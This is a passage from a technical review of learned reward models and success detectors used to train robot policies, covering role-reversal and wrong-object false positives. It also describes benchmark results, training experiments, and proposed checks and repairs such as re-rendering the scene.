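FailBench gives a more favorable picture of how detectors handle wrong-object failures. Navasardyan and colleagues examined some of the mistakes by hand and found that detectors mostly noticed when a robot handled the wrong object or one of the wrong color. Detectors were much worse at physical details, such as whether the gripper had closed on anything or whether an object had slipped. The researchers call this an impression. They followed no fixed procedure, looked at a small share of the errors, and mostly read the reasoning of a single model, Google's Gemma-4-31B.

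There is better evidence that the detectors are weak on physical details. One of FailBench's sources is a set of assembly tasks, where success can depend on a few millimeters. No detector had a balanced accuracy above 0.60 on these tasks, and the average was 0.52. Another source, based on household scenes, has 50 successes and 50 failures, and the robot handled the wrong object in half of the failures. This second source is the closest FailBench comes to a measured result on wrong objects.

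| Detector | Household scenes | Assembly tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Guardian is a special case, since it does well on the household failures partly because its developers created them. Even Gemini's 0.79 doesn't prove that it notices wrong objects. If it accepted every success, it caught 29 of the 50 failures, which could include all 25 wrong-object failures, or as few as 4 if it caught every failure of the other kind.

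FailBench's impression and the drawer test can both be right, partly because they mostly concern different models. Robometer was not among FailBench's 13 detectors, and the drawer test didn't include Gemini or Gemma. RoboReward-8B was in both and did badly in both, scoring barely above chance on the household scenes. Its specialized training may have hurt its performance. It averaged 0.62 across FailBench, while the general model it was fine-tuned from averaged 0.68 with the same prompt. On its developers' own test, RoboReward-8B had outscored that model.

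How similar the objects look also matters. The drawers in a cabinet look much alike, so a detector has to tell them apart by position. In Luo and colleagues' stacking task, the correct cube was bright red, and the wrong one was either blue or a nearly identical red. When the wrong cube was blue, Robometer's score depended more on which cube the robot had stacked than on where that cube had started. When the wrong cube was red, the starting position mattered more. Robometer gave correct stacks an average of 0.73 when the bright red cube started in one position and 0.55 when it started in the other. A stack with the wrong red cube from the first position scored 0.67, higher than a correct stack from the second.

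So Robometer can use the word "red" when the alternative is blue. Its failure with two shades of red could as easily come from poor color vision as from poor reading. Poor vision doesn't explain its failure with the drawers, whose positions are plainly visible, unless Robometer has trouble matching words like "middle" and "top" to places in an image.

### When the instruction names both objects

A cup and a block look different, and the finished stack shows which is on top. In this respect, role reversal should be easier to detect than a wrong-drawer error. If the impression reported in FailBench is right, a strong general model should at least be able to recognize what the robot did.

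But the language is harder for detectors, as it is for policies. A detector that checks only whether the robot moved an object the instruction mentions could catch most wrong-object failures in everyday scenes and still miss every role reversal.

Ambiguity might make this worse. Navasardyan and colleagues found that Gemma often identified the doubtful detail in a recording but still labeled the attempt a success. In one failed stacking attempt, its reasoning ended with the conclusion that there was no reason to believe the robot had failed. Gemma's reasoning was also longer on average when its answer was wrong (1,868 characters) than when it was right (1,464). A detector that behaves this way would need to notice the swap and also treat it as a reason to fail the run.

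False positives of this kind can also occur without role errors. *RoboReward* reports a run in which a robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel. In the last frame the robot seemed to be holding the monkey above the towel, but Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the run a perfect 5. When the researchers asked the model to describe the video, it described the robot placing the toy on the cloth. The description had the right objects in the right roles but included a final step that wasn't in the video. A role-swap test should therefore use recordings in which both stacks are clearly finished, so that role errors aren't confused with errors about whether the task was completed.

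Newer detectors such as RoboJev and GPT-6 Astra may well do better, but the formula for mixtures applies to their high averages as well.

A fair test would also have to include instructions that mean the same thing. For the same video, "put the cup on the block" and "put the cup on top of the block" should get the same score, while "put the block on the cup" should get a very different one. Without the paraphrase, we can't tell whether a score changed because of the roles or the wording. In the drawer test, replacing "middle" with "bottom" made the instruction wrong but raised the score of the same videos by 0.08. If a detector's scores can move that far in the wrong direction, a difference of 0.08 between the cup-on-block and block-on-cup instructions would be weak evidence that its scores depend on which object goes on top.

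## What policies learn when trained on these rewards

A detector's scores on recorded videos only suggest what a policy would learn from it. A direct test would be to train one policy on both an instruction and its reverse, with the same learned reward, and check whether it builds each arrangement on request. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) included this test in a larger experiment set in a very simple world.

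### A policy that learned both orders

GridLU is a five-by-five grid world with circles, triangles and squares in three colors. The agent moves like a cursor and can pick up a block and drop it elsewhere. A typical instruction means "put a red circle north of a blue square", and it is satisfied only if the circle is directly above the square. The instructions come from a small formal grammar with 15 ways to describe a block, such as "red", "circle" or "red circle". An instruction about two blocks combines one of four directions with an ordered pair of different descriptions, which gives 4 × 15 × 14 = 840 instructions. Because the pairs are ordered, each of these instructions also appears with its two descriptions swapped.

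The reward model is a small neural network $D$ that takes an instruction $c$ and an image $s$ of the grid and estimates the probability that the image shows a correct result. It learns alongside the policy by minimizing

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}\big[\ln D(c,s)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attempts}}\big[\ln(1-D(c,s))\big] .$$

The first term raises the scores of correct grids from a fixed dataset, and the second lowers the scores of grids that the policy reached. The policy earns a reward of 1 whenever $D$ is above 0.5.

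This setup produces the hard negatives that CLIP's training lacks. If the instruction is to put the circle above the square and the policy does the reverse, an image of that mistake is added to the training data as a negative example for that instruction. But as the policy improves, its correct results are labeled as negatives too. To limit this mislabeling, Bahdanau and colleagues ranked the policy's grids by score and excluded the top 75% from the negatives. This rule could also have excluded reversed arrangements, since a reward model that doesn't distinguish roles scores them highly.

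The policy evidently learned to tell the two blocks' roles apart. It succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, judged by an exact rule. The paper gives no separate figure for reversed pairs, but a policy that often confused roles could not have reached that rate. About three quarters of the episodes involved an instruction about two blocks. A policy that treated each of these instructions and its reverse alike would succeed in at most about half of those episodes, so its overall success rate could hardly exceed 63%.

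The researchers helped the main version by building its networks to follow the grammar of each instruction, with separate inputs for the two blocks. A version that processed the instruction as a plain sequence of symbols still reached 97.5%. When they held out 10% of the instructions from training, the policy did as well on those as on the rest. So a learned reward can teach a policy which object goes where, at least in a world this small.

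In another test, Bahdanau and colleagues made red squares immovable after training. The agent could still satisfy most instructions about a red square, but often only by moving the other block. Success on these instructions fell from 98% to 52%, and more training with the reward model frozen raised it to 69.3%. The reward depends only on how the grid looks, so the agent earns it for the right arrangement whichever block it moved. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent swaps the blocks' roles in the final arrangement, but not whether it moves the wrong block.

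GridLU's reward model learned from scratch on 56-by-56-pixel images. It needed about 130,000 correct examples for the best results, and it kept learning from the policy's mistakes. Robot detectors such as Robometer are large pretrained vision-language models that usually stay frozen while the policy trains. No experiment on swapped instructions seems to have used such a model as the reward, so the evidence about them comes from related errors.

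### Training a robot to open the middle drawer

The most careful of these experiments concern wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They started from a policy that had learned only by imitation and took no instruction as input, so the word "middle" could affect its further training only through the reward.

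One training run consisted of 5,040 attempts. After each attempt, Robometer received eight frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and its estimated probability of success became the reward. As a control, the researchers repeated the training with the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward. They tested all policies on the same 512 random seeds and used the exact drawer positions to label outcomes. Success required opening the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. A wrong-object failure was a failed run in which the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further.

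Over five training runs, Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. The control raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-object failures almost unchanged. Luo and colleagues also tried RoboReward-8B and the training recipe that Robometer's developers recommend, which rewards progress at every step and ends the episode once Robometer detects success. The rates in the table are the starting rates plus the measured changes.

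| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer | Successes per wrong-drawer failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 1.2 |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 1.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | 0.9 |
| Robometer's recommended recipe | 22.9% | 25.2% | 0.9 |
| Simulator's measure (control) | 31.1% | 15.7% | 2.0 |

The last column fits the first view well. A reward that can't distinguish two outcomes should make both more common and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio barely changed under the learned rewards, but rose from 1.2 to 2.0 under the control.

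The gain in success also overstates the improvement. Over eight training runs with Robometer, about half of the gain came from attempts in which the robot opened the middle drawer but also pulled the upper one further out. These attempts count as successes because the requested drawer opened. Under the control, about three quarters of the gain came from attempts that left the upper drawer alone.

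The choice of reward best explains these differences. The robot, the cabinet and the training method were the same, and policies trained on Robometer ended up about as far from the starting policy as the control policies did. Luo and colleagues also trained a small classifier on 384 runs with outcome labels from the simulator. Training a different starting policy on this classifier's output raised success by 15.8 points and slightly reduced wrong-object failures. Training that same policy on Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points.

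In that second set of runs, most of the new wrong-object failures came from runs that had achieved little before training. The researchers compared the robot's behavior on each seed before and after training with Robometer. Of the runs that had achieved little, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training mostly turned idle runs into runs that opened some drawer, whether or not it was the right one. The success and wrong-object rates both rose from the first checkpoint to the last, so stopping earlier would have reduced both.

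The effect carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials per condition. The starting policy succeeded in 10.8% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 8.3%. These rates were 17.5% and 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 20.0% and 10.0% after training with the control reward. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer failures has a wide 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, but each of the three Robometer policies had more of these failures than any control policy.

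### Why the usual checks passed

Robometer separated successes from failures on recorded runs, and success rose during training with its reward. A developer would typically check both before trusting a reward.

It passed the first because, as the previous section described, the many idle failures kept its overall AUROC high although it barely separated successes from wrong-object failures. The contrast was sharper for the policies in the second set of runs. Across 20,992 runs from before, during and after training, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but successes outscored wrong-object failures only 37% of the time. Of the 16 runs that Robometer scored highest, 13 opened the wrong drawer.

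The average scores explain the second check. Robometer gave the starting policy's successes an average of 0.64 and its wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all runs was 0.32. Under the formula for training with a penalty for change, an outcome initially becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average, and both outcomes were far above it. Successes could therefore become more common as idle runs became rarer, even though the reward hardly distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one.

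This can change when training pushes harder towards the highest scores. In a narrower form of training, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each steering the robot's movements differently. In one such run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A developer would have noticed this problem by tracking true success, but not by tracking only Robometer's score. With the simulator's measure as the reward, the same method reached 54 successes.

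Luo and colleagues tried 29 combinations of task, reward, training run and distracting object with the narrower method, and wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11. LIV, the older embedding-based model, never increased them on the drawer task, but it increased them in all four runs when it rewarded stacking a red cube with a blue one nearby. In one of those runs, correct stacks fell from 20 to 6 out of 64, and stacks with the blue cube rose from 21 to 46.

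### The same reward in two positions

The stacking experiments show that a small change can determine whether the same reward helps or harms. The instruction was to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, and the distractor was a cube of nearly the same red. The starting policy was trained on demonstrations that stacked each cube half of the time, and it chose between them mostly by position. Robometer was also biased toward one position, as the previous section described.

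Luo and colleagues predicted the results of three arrangements before training. In the first, the wrong cube was in the position that Robometer favored, so wrong stacks scored higher on average than correct ones. They expected wrong stacks to become more common. Training on Robometer's scores raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of runs, while training on true success eliminated them.

The second arrangement swapped the two cubes. Correct stacks now scored higher, and training with Robometer eliminated wrong stacks and raised success above 80%. An engineer who tested only this arrangement would conclude that Robometer can tell two shades of red apart. The result resembles the earlier example of a detector that scores the familiar stack higher under either instruction.

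The third arrangement again had the target in the less favored position, but the distractor was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer distinguished red from blue, and the policy's choice of position depended little on the distractor's color, so the clear signal from the blue cube outweighed the misleading one from the near-red cube. Wrong stacks disappeared with both distractors, and success again rose above 80%.

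In this small example, training on easier cases broke a tie in a harder one, which the proof about role-blind rewards did not rule out. But the target was always in the same position, so the policy could succeed by learning where to reach, without learning which red was meant.

### What carries over to a reversed stack

The mechanism is the same whichever detail of the instruction the robot gets wrong. If a detector scores a block on a cup almost as high as a cup on a block, and both far above an untouched table, the same training should make both stacks more common. The success rate would rise, the detector would still separate successes from most failures, and the reversed stacks would be easy to miss.

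These experiments don't show whether a detector does score the reversed stack that high, because none of the runs reversed the two objects that the instruction named. In the stacking task, the reversal would have been the wooden block on the red cube, which would have counted as a run without a stack under the researchers' labels. Robometer may have trouble with words like "middle", but that needn't affect how it handles "on".

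What a policy learns also depends on how it behaves at the start. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of runs before any training with a learned reward, and the stacking demonstrations deliberately included the wrong cube. A policy that has only seen cups placed on blocks may never put a block on a cup, in which case a false positive for the reversed stack would do no harm. The danger is greater for a general policy that has learned both stacks and doesn't reliably match them to the instruction.

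The policies received no text, so the experiments also can't show whether a policy given an instruction would learn to use it. GridLU's policy did learn to use its instructions, but its reward model was almost always right by the end of training.

### CLIP-type rewards in games

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, trained agents with embedding-based rewards on longer, multi-step tasks in three environments: the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the grid world Minigrid, and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. A written walkthrough split each task into steps, and a reward model gave the agent a reward when its behavior was similar enough to the current step. The researchers used two reward models, Pixl2R and a variant of ELLM, built on CLIP or X-CLIP (a version of CLIP for video) and fine-tuned on expert play.

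They first tested what these models ignored. They played recordings backwards, changed "do" to "do not do", and joined two recordings and their instructions, then swapped the order of either the recordings or the instructions. They also cut off half of a joined recording or instruction. The models still gave high scores to these mismatched pairs. The tests cover negation, missing steps and order in time, but none of them exchanged two objects' roles. Confusing "get the key, then open the door" with the opposite order does show an insensitivity to structure similar to confusing two stacks. The paper's example of taking a red pill instead of a blue one is a wrong-object error.

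Agents trained with Pixl2R or the ELLM variant did much worse than those trained with DEIR, a method that ignores the instructions and rewards an agent for reaching observations it hasn't seen before. Averaged over the three worlds, Pixl2R agents scored 49% below DEIR agents, and ELLM-variant agents scored 41% below. The table gives the scores, including those for BiMI, the researchers' proposed correction.

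| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM variant | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM variant with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |

The first row is perhaps the most damaging comparison, because the agents did worse with these rewards than with no extra reward at all, although the difference in Montezuma's Revenge was small. Insensitivity to structure doesn't explain all of this. Minigrid's abstract shapes look nothing like the photographs in CLIP's training data, and there the reward models often missed steps that the agent had completed.

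Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than such misses. They treat the reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to the goal. Crediting a step the agent hasn't completed makes the estimate too high, because the agent still has to go back and complete it. Earlier theory limits how far such an estimate can make a learner fall short of the best policy, provided that the estimate is never too high. A missed reward doesn't violate this condition, but a single false positive can, and then the limit no longer applies. This gives a reason to expect more harm from false positives but doesn't establish it, because a learner without the guarantee won't necessarily do worse.

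They also tested the claim with artificial errors. One version of a perfect reward model withheld a percentage of the true rewards, and another gave rewards a tenth of the normal size in the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false positives hurt more, despite their small size. The comparison isn't quite even, because a game presumably has far more irrelevant states than steps to complete, so the same percentage produces many more false positives. Still, a false positive gives the agent a wrong state to aim for, while a missed reward only slows learning.

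BiMI makes the reward harder to earn. It pays at most once for each instruction, and only if the similarity score $s$ exceeds a threshold $q$ that 90% of known correct examples pass. It then subtracts $p(l)$, the share of recent rewards that came from instruction $l$, so that a reward that fires all the time counts for less:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[s \ge q] - p(l),\; 0\big) .$$

The bracket is 1 if the score passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. In Minigrid, this tripled Pixl2R's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI and DEIR together reached 0.267 with Pixl2R, well above either alone. In Crafter, BiMI made both models worse, probably because the agent has to repeat actions such as drinking water, and BiMI gives smaller rewards for frequent actions. Even with DEIR added, the Crafter scores were 11.0 and 13.1, below the 16.8 that agents reached without any extra reward.

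BiMI can't fix a role-blind score. If both stacks pass the threshold, they earn the same reward, $1-p(l)$, because the amount subtracted depends only on the instruction. The original argument therefore still applies.

### Rewards that come too early

Huang and colleagues deliberately left out generative models, but these can also produce false positives that make training fail. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, a simulated robot had to assemble a nut. The detector was a general vision-language model, and it often labeled the task complete when the robot had only picked up the nut. In five training runs, the reward increased steadily, but the robot never completed the task.

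This error is about timing, not roles, and it had a worse effect than the wrong-drawer error. The policy could collect the full reward by picking up the nut, without attempting the harder step of assembling it. Rewarding a reversed stack could have a similar effect if that stack were much easier to build than the correct one, such as a cup on a block when the instruction asks for a block on a cup.

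The paper's remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before training begins. A second vision-language model sees a few demonstrations (between 3 and 10) and examples of the detector's mistakes, and it proposes a more precise wording. The method keeps the new wording if it improves

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01\,\text{TPR} ,$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the detector rejects and TPR the share of finished clips that it accepts. The tiny weight on acceptance reflects the view that false positives are the greater danger. It also means that a wording under which the detector rejects everything scores 1.00, almost as high as the perfect 1.01. The researchers therefore repeat the search from different starting points and keep the best result. Policies trained with the new wording did better on simulated tasks. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, they did about as well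 as policies trained with true rewards.

This method would detect swapped roles only by luck. Its unfinished clips are the earlier parts of successful demonstrations, so none of them shows a finished stack with the objects reversed. A wording that says the cup must end up above the block might help the detector, but the search would have no basis for selecting it. A single recording of the wrong stack, labeled as a failure, would provide that basis.

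Liang and colleagues observed false positives of another kind while training a real robot arm. They started from a general policy that succeeded in 20% of trials on a one-stage task. With RoboReward-4B as the reward, success rose to 55%, and with their own Robometer it rose to 85% within 45 minutes. They attribute the difference mainly to RoboReward often giving the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object. That reward ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

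Robometer therefore avoided wrong-object rewards on this robot but gave many in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments. The tasks differ too much to say why, though the similarity of the drawers probably plays a part. The comparison lacks a control with true rewards, so it can't show how much RoboReward's false positives hurt learning. They didn't prevent learning on the simpler task, where success still nearly tripled.

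### Where learned rewards worked

*RoboReward* reports better results. A real robot arm practiced two tasks with three different sources of reward. The table shows the success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Pull the drawer out |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgment | 75% | 90% |

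On the drawer task, RoboReward-8B came close to human judgment, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was far behind. The two models rank in the same order for accuracy on the test set built by RoboReward's developers. In simulation, the developers compared reward models at several stages of training across three tasks and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy and the success of the resulting policies. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with Robometer. Policies learned two simulated tasks faster when trained with versions that ranked attempts more accurately.

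These results count against a blanket claim that vision-language models are too unreliable to train robots, and they support the second view's prediction that better detectors produce better policies. But a correlation of 0.83 still leaves about 31% of the variation in policy success unexplained. The correlation also comes from models that were improving at their task overall. Two models with the same average accuracy could differ completely on one rare kind of failure, and that difference would affect a policy's training if the policy produced that failure often enough.

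On drawer-opening tasks, RoboReward-8B raised success from 10% to 80% in its developers' experiment but only from 17.2% to 23.1% in Luo and colleagues' simulation, where wrong-drawer failures rose more than successes did. Differences in the robots, training methods or instructions could explain the gap. A detector that accepts any opened drawer is correct for the developers' instruction, "Pull the drawer out", but produces false positives for Luo and colleagues' instruction, "Open the middle drawer", when the robot opens a different one.

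The developers also found that training on the simulated tasks was faster with learned rewards for partial progress than with a learned success-or-failure reward. Credit for partial progress helps a robot that hasn't yet built anything, but it also raises the score of a reversed stack, where the roles are swapped, if the detector rates it as nearly right.

Neither paper paired any of its real-robot tasks with the reverse task. A high success rate at putting a monkey on a towel shows that the reward favors that result over the robot's usual failures. Testing whether the reward favors it because of the words would require asking the same robot to put the towel on the monkey.

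## Checks before training and ways to repair the reward

Before training a robot, a developer can stage both the monkey on the towel and the towel on the monkey, and check whether the reward model scores the second as highly as the first. If it does, the developer can still repair or replace the reward.

### The role-swap test for a reward

The test needs two instructions that exchange the parts of two objects, and recordings of both results. For the cup and the block, the steps are:

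1. Record the finished cup on the block and the finished block on the cup several times each, with the same camera and with the gripper clear of the stack.
2. Score every recording under both instructions.
3. For each instruction, subtract the reversed stack's average score from the right stack's. The detector passes only if this margin is positive under both instructions.
4. Report both margins, together with the highest scores that any reversed stack received.

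Here is an invented result:

| Instruction | Cup on block | Block on cup | Margin of the right stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cup on the block | 0.92 | 0.61 | +0.31 |
| Put the block on the cup | 0.78 | 0.70 | −0.08 |

This detector would pass Winoground's text score, because each recording scores higher under its own instruction. But the wrong stack earns more reward than the right one under "put the block on the cup". With the penalty for change at $\beta = 0.25$, training would multiply the right stack's odds by 0.73 under that instruction and by about 3.5 under the other. The average margin is +0.115, so a developer who reported only the average would miss the problem.

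A positive margin can still be too small to overcome the policy's initial tendency toward reversed stacks, so a report should also give $\beta$ and the initial ratio of reversed to correct stacks. The recordings should vary in their starting positions, because Robometer's score for a stacked cube depended partly on where the cube had started. In a test with a single layout, such an effect could look like sensitivity to roles.

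A rewording test should accompany the role-swap test. Suppose another detector passes the role-swap test with margins of +0.30 and +0.25, but has a margin of −0.28 on "make sure the block ends up under the cup". The detector has probably learned that the first noun goes on top, and this sentence names the block first.

*D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of a reasonable size for such a test. Its benchmark has 54 recordings of 14 robot tasks, with ten model-written paraphrases of each instruction. For a role-swap test, a person should check the paraphrases, because the model writing them might swap the roles. A margin smaller than the spread of scores across correct paraphrases is weak evidence.

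Researchers already run larger tests of this type. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) scored videos of 17 unfamiliar simulated tasks under all 17 instructions. Memmel and colleagues did the same with their own tasks and reported the share of each instruction's total reward that went to the matching video. This measure holds the instruction fixed, as training does, but its average can hide confusion between two tasks with swapped roles. If a detector scores the two stacks equally in a grid of ten tasks and gives every other mismatch zero, 90% of the reward still goes to matching videos on average.

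### A check on the policy's own runs

Staged recordings don't show what a particular policy will do with the reward. Luo and colleagues propose a check that starts from the policy's own behavior:

1. Run the initial policy once from the starting positions planned for the evaluation.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
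4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average score of the runs they compete with. If the wrong-object failures score higher, expect training to make them more common.

A failed run competes with the runs the policy could produce instead. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer run could take the place of any other run, so Luo and colleagues compared it with the average of all runs. In the stacking task, the policy mainly chose which position to reach for, so a wrong stack took the place of a correct one, and they compared it only with correct stacks.

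The check covered nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward. The last column gives the share of wrong-object failures before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Competing score | Expected to rise? | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recommended recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
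| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, wrong cube in the favored position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, cubes exchanged | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red and blue distractors | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

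All nine predictions held when Luo and colleagues compared each policy with one trained on true rewards. They made seven before training and the other two, for Robometer's ordinary score on the drawer task, afterwards. The rise from 14% to 16% also occurred with true rewards, so it doesn't count against the repaired reward.

The record is impressive for such a simple rule, but developers can make mistakes in the fourth step. With the cubes exchanged, wrong stacks averaged 0.52, below the 0.73 for correct stacks but above the 0.34 for all runs. A developer who used the drawer task's comparison here would have expected training to increase wrong stacks, but it eliminated them. Luo and colleagues chose the right comparison because they had swapped the cubes and seen that the policy mostly kept reaching for the same position. Nine studies of two tasks can't show how often other developers would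 choose correctly.

The check took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. On a physical robot, a person can label the runs from video. In 120 videos of the starting policy, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all runs, so the check gave the same warning on real images.

### Checking for reversed stacks

To adapt the check to role reversal, a developer would label reversed stacks instead of wrong-object failures and run the policy under both instructions. Take the policy from the earlier example, which builds the right stack in 2% of runs, the reversed one in 10% and none in 88%. Suppose the detector gives the right stack 0.9 and a run without a stack 0.1. If $r$ is the reversed stack's score, it stays below the average of all runs only if

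$$r < 0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.10\,r + 0.88 \times 0.1 ,$$

which means $r$ below about 0.12. So even a detector that gives the reversed stack 0.5, and passes the role-swap test with a margin of 0.4, gets a warning. The warning is correct, because at $\beta = 0.25$ each stack would end up at about 26% of runs, as calculated earlier. The role-swap margin predicts whether the balance between the two stacks improves, while this check predicts whether reversed stacks become more common. Both can happen at once when most runs start out idle.

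If the initial policy never builds the reversed stack in 512 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, by the usual 95% bound. At that rate, 5,040 training attempts would produce about 30 reversed stacks, each of which might receive a high reward. Such a rare error does little harm if correct stacks are common from the start, because a role-blind reward tends, at best, to preserve the ratio of correct to reversed stacks. If neither stack appears in the 512 runs, that ratio is unknown and the check has nothing to score.

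The developer then has to get the missing recordings another way, and an easy one is to run the policy itself under the opposite instruction. If the policy puts the block on the cup when asked to, the developer can score those recordings under "put the cup on the block".

Otherwise someone has to stage the failure. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compares several ways to do this. In the most laborious one, an operator guides the robot's arm through the failure by hand, puts the objects back, and then films the robot repeating the motion. Filming a person who makes the same mistake takes much less work, but the detector then sees a hand instead of a robot. A simulated copy of the scene takes work to set up, but generating more failures then takes almost none. A role-swap test needs only a few recordings of each stack, so the most laborious method may well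 be practical, and it produces images closest to those the detector will score in training.

### Putting the other objects back

When the check gives a warning, training more gently or stopping early only limits the damage. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments with Robometer, wrong-object failures kept increasing as the policy moved further from its starting point. The researchers instead changed the images that the reward model scores.

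After each simulated run, their program restores the scene at each of the eight moments for which Robometer is given an image. It returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its initial position, leaves the robot and the named objects as they were at that moment, and renders the image again. If the robot opened the upper drawer when the instruction named the middle one, the new images show the upper drawer as it was at the start. Robometer then scores the new images under the original instruction.

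This re-rendered reward lowered the average score of wrong-drawer runs from 0.61 to 0.19 but barely changed the average for successful runs, which went from 0.64 to 0.61. Policies trained on it matched those trained on true rewards. In the stacking arrangement that had ended with 69% wrong stacks, three training runs with the re-rendered reward ended with none, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained in simulation on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer, and succeeded about as often.

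Two controls show that the improvement came from putting the objects back. When the program rendered the images again without moving anything, wrong-object failures still increased in both tasks. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, cut successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the policy had also moved another drawer by more than 1 mm, so the rule would have given them no reward.

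The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit a scene. It also can't catch role reversal. The instruction "put the cup on the block" names both the cup and the block, so the program would leave both in place. The images would still show the block on the cup, and a role-blind detector would give them the same high score as before.

### A variant that puts back only the reference object

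A small change might extend the method to swapped roles, though nobody seems to have tested it. In "put the cup on the block", the block is the reference object, so the robot doesn't need to move it. After the run, the program could put back the block as well as the unnamed objects, leaving only the cup where it ended up.

If the robot put the cup on the block, the block never moved, and the images stay the same. If it put the block on the cup, the block returns to its place on the table and the cup stands alone. The reversed run then shows no stack, so the detector no longer has to tell the two stacks apart. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.25$, the reversed run's score would fall from 0.9 to 0.1. The trained policy would then build the right stack in 33% of runs instead of 13%, and the reversed one in 7% instead of 64%. The variant should also catch a robot that pulls the block in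 front of the cup instead of putting the cup behind the block.

But there are several cases in which it would fail:

- The robot bumps the block while putting the cup on it. Moving the block back even a few centimeters could leave the cup hanging in the air, and a success would lose its reward. The program could ignore small movements, at the cost of missing small errors.
- The block is already on the cup at the start. Putting it back recreates the reversed stack, so a role-blind detector would reward a robot that does nothing.
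- The task requires moving the reference object. To put the block under the cup, the robot has to lift the cup.
- The robot builds the reversed stack exactly where the block used to stand. The two objects then overlap in the edited images, and nobody knows how a detector would score that. A policy might even learn to exploit it.

The program must also identify which noun is the reference object, so in effect it extracts the roles from the sentence instead of the detector. A simulator with this information and all the object positions could often check the result directly, so the variant would be most useful for relations that are hard to define by a rule, such as a towel draped over a chair.

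### Computing the relation directly

For stacking, such a rule is easy to write. Luo and colleagues' simulator counted a red cube as stacked on the wooden block if its position was within 6 mm of the correct value, its height was within 12 mm, and its tilt was no more than 20 degrees. The cube also had to be touching the block and not the gripper for the last three control steps. A rule like this can't confuse above(cup, block) with above(block, cup), because it treats them as different conditions.

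*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) uses such relations as goals for a simulated robot arm with three blocks. A list of yes-or-no entries records which blocks are close together and which are on top of which others. There are 35 possible goals, including stacks and pyramids, and the arm earns a point for each pair of blocks whose relations match the goal. Because "on top of" has a separate entry for each order of two blocks, a pair stacked in the wrong order doesn't earn its point.

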